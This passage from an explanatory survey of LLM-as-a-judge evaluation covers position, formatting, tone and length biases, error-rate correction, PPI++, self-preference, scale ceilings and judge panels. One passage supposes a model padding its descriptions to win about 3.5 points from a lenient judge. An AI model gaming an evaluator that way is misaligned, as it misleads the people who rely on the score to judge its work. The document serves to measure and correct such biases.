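*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* ran the swap test on 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. It compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Soumik instead gave judges identical answers and let them declare a tie. *PRIMEAPE* showed its twelve judges real answers in both orders and also allowed ties.

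| Source | Judges | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* | Five from 2026 | Different | Swapping changes 1 to 6 more verdicts per 100 than repetition does |
| *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Different | 21 and 37 more per 100 |
| Soumik | Five, tested in 2025 | Identical | Lean of at most 4 points |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Twelve, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Different | Average lean of 14 points to the first slot |

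Newer models explain part of the difference. The first two rows use the same questions and prompt, so the fall from 37 and 21 to between 1 and 6 must be due to the judges. *PRIMEAPE* has a similar divide. Seven of its judges lean to the first slot by 13 to 48 points, and Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, leans the most. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B lean by at most 1 point, and GPT-5 leans to the second slot by 7.

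Age can't explain the results for GPT-4o, which barely favors either position in Soumik's test but has an excess of 21 per 100 in the other. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the more likely reason is that identical answers are an easy case. A judge can recognize that they are the same and declare a tie, even if position would sway it between different answers of similar quality.

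Soumik's data support this. On the MT-Bench comparisons, counting verdicts that reversed when the answers were swapped as ties raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%. The counts also suggest a modest bias toward the answer shown first. Under the same rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts for the answer originally shown first fell from 214 to 180, while those for the other answer fell only from 174 to 166. The answer originally shown first lost more verdicts than the other with all five judges.

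Reversals are also more common when the two answers are close. The decision models show this most directly because they report probabilities. Across most of the bias tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A test set of obvious comparisons will therefore make almost any judge look free of position bias. A developer comparing two versions of the same model will mostly have close pairs, where position matters more.

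The choice of measure also matters. In *PRIMEAPE*, Qwen3-32B has almost no net preference for either slot, yet only 68% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. It chose the first slot both times in 4.9% of its decisions and the second slot both times in 5.7%, so the two nearly cancel out. The remaining changes involved a tie or an unreadable verdict. The researchers ran each request only once, so it is unclear how much of this inconsistency the swap caused.

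*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that swapping the order of the answers changed 15% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts, while repeating the same comparison changed 9%, a gap of about 6 points. But moving an answer to the second slot changed its share of wins by no more than 2 points, so Haiku has no clear preference for either slot. Qwen3.8-27B has the same gap but favors the first slot by 6 to 8 points.

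The paper counts an effect as a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 changes per 100, and none of the 2026 judges meets that criterion. But the intervals for Haiku and Qwen3.8-27B extend to 9 or 10, so a bias of that size remains possible. All eight decision models exceed the threshold, with excesses of 8 to 24, despite a prompt instruction to ignore the order. Two of them use Qwen3.8-27B as their base model. An evaluator who replaces an LLM judge with a cheaper decision model may therefore reintroduce position bias.

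Running both orders is still worthwhile with these models, because averaging a decision model's two probabilities necessarily removes its position bias. Doing so doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

### Formatting and tone

Soumik found a much larger bias towards formatting than towards position. Judges compared plain prose with a markdown version of the same content, which had headings, lists and bold text, and each pair appeared in both orders. The share of verdicts for markdown exceeded the share for prose by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 10 for GPT-4o.

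Readers may also find formatted answers easier to use, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 97% of the same pairs and GPT-4o for 53%. Two people are too few to establish what readers prefer, and these two agreed on only about half the pairs. But their figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, much smaller than the 40-point gap to Gemini.

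The preference was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, and weak or absent for creative writing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it from 76 to 60 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 for Claude. Converting every answer to plain text before grading removes the difference, but an evaluator shouldn't do this if readability is one of the categories.

Tone has a large effect on the newest judges too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested judges on answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 points less often. This drop may not all be bias, because both answers in each pair were meant to be correct and the better one was better because it was clearer. An angry explanation of a sum may really be less clear. The rewritten answers came from an earlier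 benchmark, CALM, and the researchers added no human checks beyond those CALM's creators had reported.

### Why longer answers may deserve higher scores

A judge that often prefers longer answers is not necessarily biased, because a longer answer may contain a step, a useful example or a warning that the shorter one omits. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, but people chose it in 60.2% of the same comparisons. If the people were right, only the 4.7-point difference is length bias, but the bias is larger if they also overrated long answers.

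Evaluators have three main ways to separate length from quality. They can add text that contains nothing new, compare answers of similar length, or estimate the effect of length with a regression.

#### Padding without content

Padding tests come closest to a controlled experiment on length, because the evaluator changes one answer and checks whether the verdict changes. Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers without adding facts, typically from about 64 words to 178, then had judges compare each answer with its expansion. Llama 3.3 70B favored the longer version by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o favored the shorter version by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 12, but with only 50 pairs, these two results may be due to chance.

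A judge that always preferred short answers would do well on the padding test, so Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges, including those that didn't reward padding, chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o went from a slight preference for the shorter version to a 26-point preference for the longer one. The same prompt reduced the bias towards markdown in other judges, so an evaluator who fixes one bias should test again for the others.

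Soumik corrected an error similar to the one in *JudgeSense*. The original analysis treated the answer in the first slot as the longer one, but it was shorter in 16 of the 50 pairs. The figures above come from the corrected analysis, which compares the actual lengths.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that all five 2026 judges were biased against longer answers, the reverse of the usual length bias. The researchers took pairs of correct answers of roughly equal length and padded one answer in each pair with redundant phrases. One padded answer begins, "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book." Padding the better answer made the judges choose it 10 to 19 points less often. Padding the worse answer hardly changed their verdicts because they already rejected it nearly every time, so an evaluator who pads only the worse answers would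 miss the bias.

Padding either answer made GPT-3.5 Turbo favor it more, by 9 to 13 points. Newer models may have learned to penalize filler, but the prompts may also help explain the contrast with Soumik's results. The 2026 judges were told not to let length influence them, while Soumik's basic prompt asked only for a verdict with reasons.

Whether penalizing redundant phrases is a bias depends on what the judge is supposed to grade. Redundant phrases make an answer less clear, so a judge of overall quality may be right to mark it down. A judge of factual accuracy should not, because the redundancy doesn't change the facts.

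All three studies used pairwise comparisons, so they don't show how length affects yes/no verdicts. An evaluator can test this by padding descriptions whose verdicts are known and having the judge grade them again. In the running example, the judge accepts 33 of the 67 wrong descriptions of the speaker's goal. If it accepted 40 of them after padding, its false positive rate would rise by about 10 points, and a model that padded its descriptions this way would gain about 3.5 points on its score from wrong descriptions alone.

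#### Pairs of similar length

The evaluator can also leave the answers unchanged and look only at pairs of similar length. *PRIMEAPE* did this for its overall-quality category. When the two lengths differed by less than 25%, judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did (a difference of −0.2 points). When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did.

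This pattern is consistent with length bias but doesn't prove it. Answers of very different lengths usually differ in content too, and the judges may value the extra content more than people do. The gap also varies by category, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness.

Matching answers by length makes a comparison between two models fairer, but it discards data. If one model nearly always writes longer answers, the few matched pairs will come from unusual questions, and the result may not hold for the rest.

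#### Regression on length

A regression uses all the pairs. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The method predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. In simplified form:

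log-odds of a win = model effect + b × length difference + instruction effect

The evaluator fits this equation to the judge's verdicts, then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.41. If length contributes 0.30, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

The calculation doesn't show whether the model deserved those 7 points. If its answers are longer because they include steps missing from the baseline's answers, the regression removes credit for those steps along with any reward for padding. If people have also judged some of the comparisons, the evaluator can add their verdicts to the regression. The length term then estimates how much more the judge favours long answers than people do on the same pairs.

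## Preventing bias or correcting the reported number

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct the reported score without changing the judge. This works well only when the judge is accurate, so correction can't fully replace prevention.

### Solving for the true share

The pass rate that a judge reports is p = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × q, where q is the true share of positives. Subtracting FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives

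q = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Lee and colleagues recommend. In the running example, the judge accepts 80% of all descriptions of the speaker's goal and 95% of the right ones. The corrected score then depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Calculation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (shuffled pairs) | 0.65 / 0.80 | 81% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 77% |
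| 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 73% |
| 0.50 (the model's own mistakes) | 0.30 / 0.45 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.35 | 57% |

The formula needs the judge's false positive rate on the model's own mistakes, which are usually harder to reject than shuffled pairs. The rate on shuffled pairs can give only an upper limit on the true share, which is 81% if the model's mistakes are at least as hard to reject. That limit is above the 80% the judge reported, so it doesn't help here.

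### How wide the corrected interval is

The evaluator has to estimate both error rates from a limited number of human labels, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected score. Suppose the judge graded n items for the score, and people found m₁ positives and m₀ negatives in a separate labelled sample. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + q² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

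The three terms in the brackets come from the sampling errors of the pass rate, the false positive rate and the true positive rate. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction.

If people label another 200 randomly chosen descriptions and find 133 right and 67 wrong, the interval around the corrected 67% runs from about 51% to 83%, which is wide enough to include the uncorrected 80%. Having the judge grade many more transcripts shrinks only the first term, so even with unlimited transcripts the interval would run from 56% to 77%.

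Lee and colleagues adjust this formula for small samples, mainly by adding one accepted and one rejected item to each labelled group. In simulations of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, about 95% of their intervals contained the true score. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true score. They also estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

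### What the judge adds to the labels

The 200 human labels also give a score without the judge. People found 133 of the 200 descriptions right, which is 67% with a margin of error of 6.5 points. The corrected score has a margin of 10.4 points even if the judge rates an unlimited number of descriptions, so an evaluator with this judge would do better to report the score from the human labels alone.

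Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score, given unlimited judge calls, is more precise than the labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on positives and negatives, and its accuracy is below about 85%, the corrected score is less precise whatever the true share of positives. At 90% accuracy, the corrected score is more precise when the true share is between about 17% and 83%.

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It starts from the share of positives that people found and adjusts it by how unusual the labelled sample looks to the judge:

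q = y + λ × (p − pₗ)

Here y is the share of labelled items that people accepted, pₗ is the share of those items that the judge accepted, and p is the share of all the other items that the judge accepted. A version called PPI++ chooses the weight λ to minimize the variance, which gives about 0.63 in the example. If people accepted 64% of the labelled descriptions, and the judge accepted 78% of those and 80% of the rest, the estimate would be 64 + 0.63 × (80 − 78), or about 65%. When the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

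The table compares the margins of error for 200 random labels and unlimited judge calls when two thirds of the descriptions are right and the judge's TPR is 0.95.

| Method | FPR of 0.50 | FPR of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 points | ±6.5 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±10.4 points | ±4.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points | ±3.4 points |

A judge with a false positive rate of 0.50 adds little precision beyond the labels alone under either method, while one with a rate of 0.10 makes the score much more precise.

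PPI++ needs labels from a random sample of the outputs it is scoring. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled set has a different share of positives from the test set. Their correction allows that share to differ, but requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets.

### How to divide the labels

An evaluator who draws on a pool of older labelled items can choose how many positives and negatives to include. The variance of the error-rate correction is lowest when

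m₀ / m₁ = (1 − q)/q × √[ FPR(1 − FPR) / (TPR(1 − TPR)) ]

In the example this ratio is 1.15, so 200 labels should cover about 107 negatives and 93 positives. Lee and colleagues give a simpler rule, (1/p − 1) × √[FPR / (1 − TPR)], and suggest first estimating the rates from a pilot of about ten items of each kind. Their rule would give 88 negatives and 112 positives, but it assumes that the judge is accurate on both groups, which is not the case here. The difference hardly matters, because with unlimited judging either division, or an even split, leaves a margin of 9.6 to 9.8 points, compared with 10.4 for a random sample.

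Extra negatives are hard to find because nobody knows which descriptions are wrong until someone labels them. Taking them from the descriptions that the judge rejected would make the estimated false positive rate too low, because the judge got every negative there right. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting the labels. For example, people could label all 40 rejected descriptions and a random 80 of the 160 accepted ones, and the evaluator would then count each of the 80 twice.

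### When the correction misleads

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it becomes unstable when the two rates are close. If they differ by only 0.10, a sampling error of 3 points in the pass rate becomes an error of 30 points in the corrected score. If they are equal, the judge accepts right and wrong descriptions equally often, and its score contains no information about q. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the example's judge accepted 48% of a new model's descriptions, the corrected score would be below zero. Lee and colleagues cut off intervals at 0 and 1, but an evaluator who gets a clearly negative score should suspect that the error rates have changed.

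A more common danger is that the rates differ between the models being compared. Suppose model B also gets two thirds of the goals right, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge accepts 60% of them instead of 50%. The judge reports 83% for B and 80% for the original model. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the original model's rates, B gets 74% and the original model 67%, which widens B's false lead from 3 points to 7.

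*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a severe case on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Correction, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
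| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, the judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models with the same rates made the wrong result much worse, and the interval did not reveal the error. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead.

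The paper recommends calculating TPR − FPR for each model and checking whether the values differ. A clear difference, as in biology, rules out using shared rates, but shared rates can still mislead when there is no clear difference. In mathematics, the interval for the difference between the two values included zero, yet the correction using shared rates still showed a lead for Qwen that didn't exist.

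This check needs many labels for every model, so sharing error rates saves less work than it appears to. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) audited 48 responses for each condition it compared and acknowledges that this was too few to estimate the difference in error rates precisely. Its reference labels also came from language models, which could agree with one another and still be wrong.

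### Regression models of judge bias

Error rates show how often a judge is wrong but not why. The regression framework that Dubois and colleagues developed at UK AISI splits a score into parts. For a rating from 1 to 10, it assumes an underlying continuous value:

value = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect + b × length

The regression also estimates cutpoints, which divide the continuous scale into ten ratings. A value between the third and fourth cutpoints becomes a 4. For yes/no verdicts, the value is the log-odds of a yes.

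The grader effect captures a judge's leniency, and the grader-by-model effect captures self-preference. The framework can also detect judges that are unusually harsh on particular items, or whose pairwise preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A).

The paper demonstrates the method on simulated scores. In a first analysis of 100 graded answers, the judge was stricter than the human grader, and model A was better than model B. When the researchers added a second judge, each judge seemed to favour the model from its own family, but the intervals overlapped, so this was uncertain. In another analysis, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that works for more than two graders, was below zero, meaning the graders agreed less than they would by chance. Alpha rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's average strictness. Most of the disagreement was therefore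 a constant difference in strictness, which an evaluator can subtract, rather than noise.

Regression and error-rate correction make different assumptions and can give different estimates for a new model. In the running example, the judge accepts 80% of descriptions (odds of 4 to 1) and people accept two thirds (2 to 1). A regression with only a grader effect and a model effect therefore estimates that the judge doubles the odds. If the judge accepts 90% of a new model's descriptions (9 to 1), the regression halves those odds to 4.5 to 1, for an estimated true share of 82%. The error-rate formula gives 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%. Determining which estimate is closer requires human labels for the new model.

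A regression also needs a reference that doesn't come from the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) used human scores as the reference on real data and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. These patterns held with a different reference, but the paper warns that simply replacing human scores with judges' scores would be circular.

Judges can also differ too much for one correction to work for all of them. In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, the standard deviation of self-preference between judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points on a seven-point scale, so correcting every judge by the average bias would have overcorrected some and undercorrected others.

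### Scores near the ends of the scale

The limits of a rating scale can look like bias. A common audit compares how much more generous one judge is than another towards two different models, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose judge A is exactly one point more lenient than judge B towards everyone, on a scale that ends at 5:

| | Judge B | Judge A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X's answer | 3 | 4 | +1 |
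| Model Y's answer | 5 | 5 (would be 6) | 0 |

Judge A seems to favour model X by a full point, so if X is judge A's own model, the audit wrongly reports self-preference.

An ordered regression reduces the ceiling effect because it treats a top score of 5 as any value above the last cutpoint. But it can't recover differences between answers that all got the top score. A simpler check is to repeat the analysis without scores near the limit. Kapetanovic and colleagues used this check to test their finding that an earlier score in the prompt lowers a judge's rating. Away from the top of the scale, 50 of 60 effects were still negative, and the average was −0.23 points, so the ceiling couldn't fully explain the result.

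A judge that rarely uses one end of the scale can hide a real effect. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots reinforce users' one-sided emotional attachment to them by comparing each test score with a control score. One of its judges rarely gave a 0, which raised the control scores and shrank the differences. In one set of 24 comparisons, 12 effects were significant with this judge's scores and 22 with the other judge's. The effect changed direction in seven comparisons, although the two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically.

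### Averaging several judges

Without human labels, evaluators often average several verdicts and hope the errors cancel out. How well this works depends on how correlated the errors are. At a correlation of 0, one verdict's error gives no information about another's, and at a correlation of 1, the verdicts are always right or wrong together.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured this on LLMBar by running the same judge several times at temperature 0.7. The error correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. With a correlation of ρ, K votes carry about as much information as

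K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.70 are worth 1.3. Increasing the number of votes from one to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 judge only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Panels of different models also gained less than independent errors would predict, but the paper doesn't give their correlations.

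Majority voting can't correct an error that every judge makes. Suppose that all the judges accept the same quarter of the wrong descriptions, as happened with the invalid feedback in Jain and colleagues' study, and that each judge independently accepts 5% of the rest. A single judge then has a false positive rate of 29%. If all its errors were independent of the other judges', a majority of five would reduce the rate to about 15%. With the shared errors, the majority still accepts 25%, and adding more judges can't lower the rate further.

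Judges that share errors agree with one another, so their agreement can be misleading. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| Category | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
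| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two categories, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. The gap was smaller for task quality, which had requirements a rater could verify. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging more judges moved the scores towards what the judges had in common rather than towards the human scores. The gap was larger still when four of the five judges graded a separate set of health answers.

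Length may be one of these shared influences. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Random error in the human ratings could explain part of the difference, but an average of these judges' ratings would still depend heavily on length.

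Panels are better at removing differences in strictness between judges. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose rotating the judges instead of having each one grade everything. With four judges and 200 transcripts, the evaluator shuffles the transcripts and assigns the judges in turn, so that each grades 50. If the judges would accept 80%, 75%, 70% and 55% of all the descriptions, the rotation reports about 70%, while a single judge could report as little as 55% or as much as 80%. The rotation takes 200 calls, the same number as a single judge.

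Zhu and colleagues tested this with five models that answered the MT-Bench questions and also judged every answer. They then simulated cheaper designs with five judge calls per question, and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

| Design | Different winner |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
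| Rotation over five answers | 20% |

One judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, ranked itself tied for first, although the full panel ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues see this as consistent with self-preference. But that judge gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 points out of 10, so it may have been unable to tell them apart.

The usual correlation measures can miss these differences in strictness, because adding a point to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the judges' correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, even though differences in strictness were the largest effect in the data.

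Zhu and colleagues compared the rotation's scores with the panel's own average, so their results don't show that rotation brings scores closer to the truth. If every judge accepts the same plausible mistakes, both the rotation's scores and the panel's average are too high. An evaluator can treat the whole rotation as one judge and measure its error rates with human labels. Those rates are the averages of the individual judges' rates, so the correction formula still applies as long as each judge keeps grading the same share of the items.
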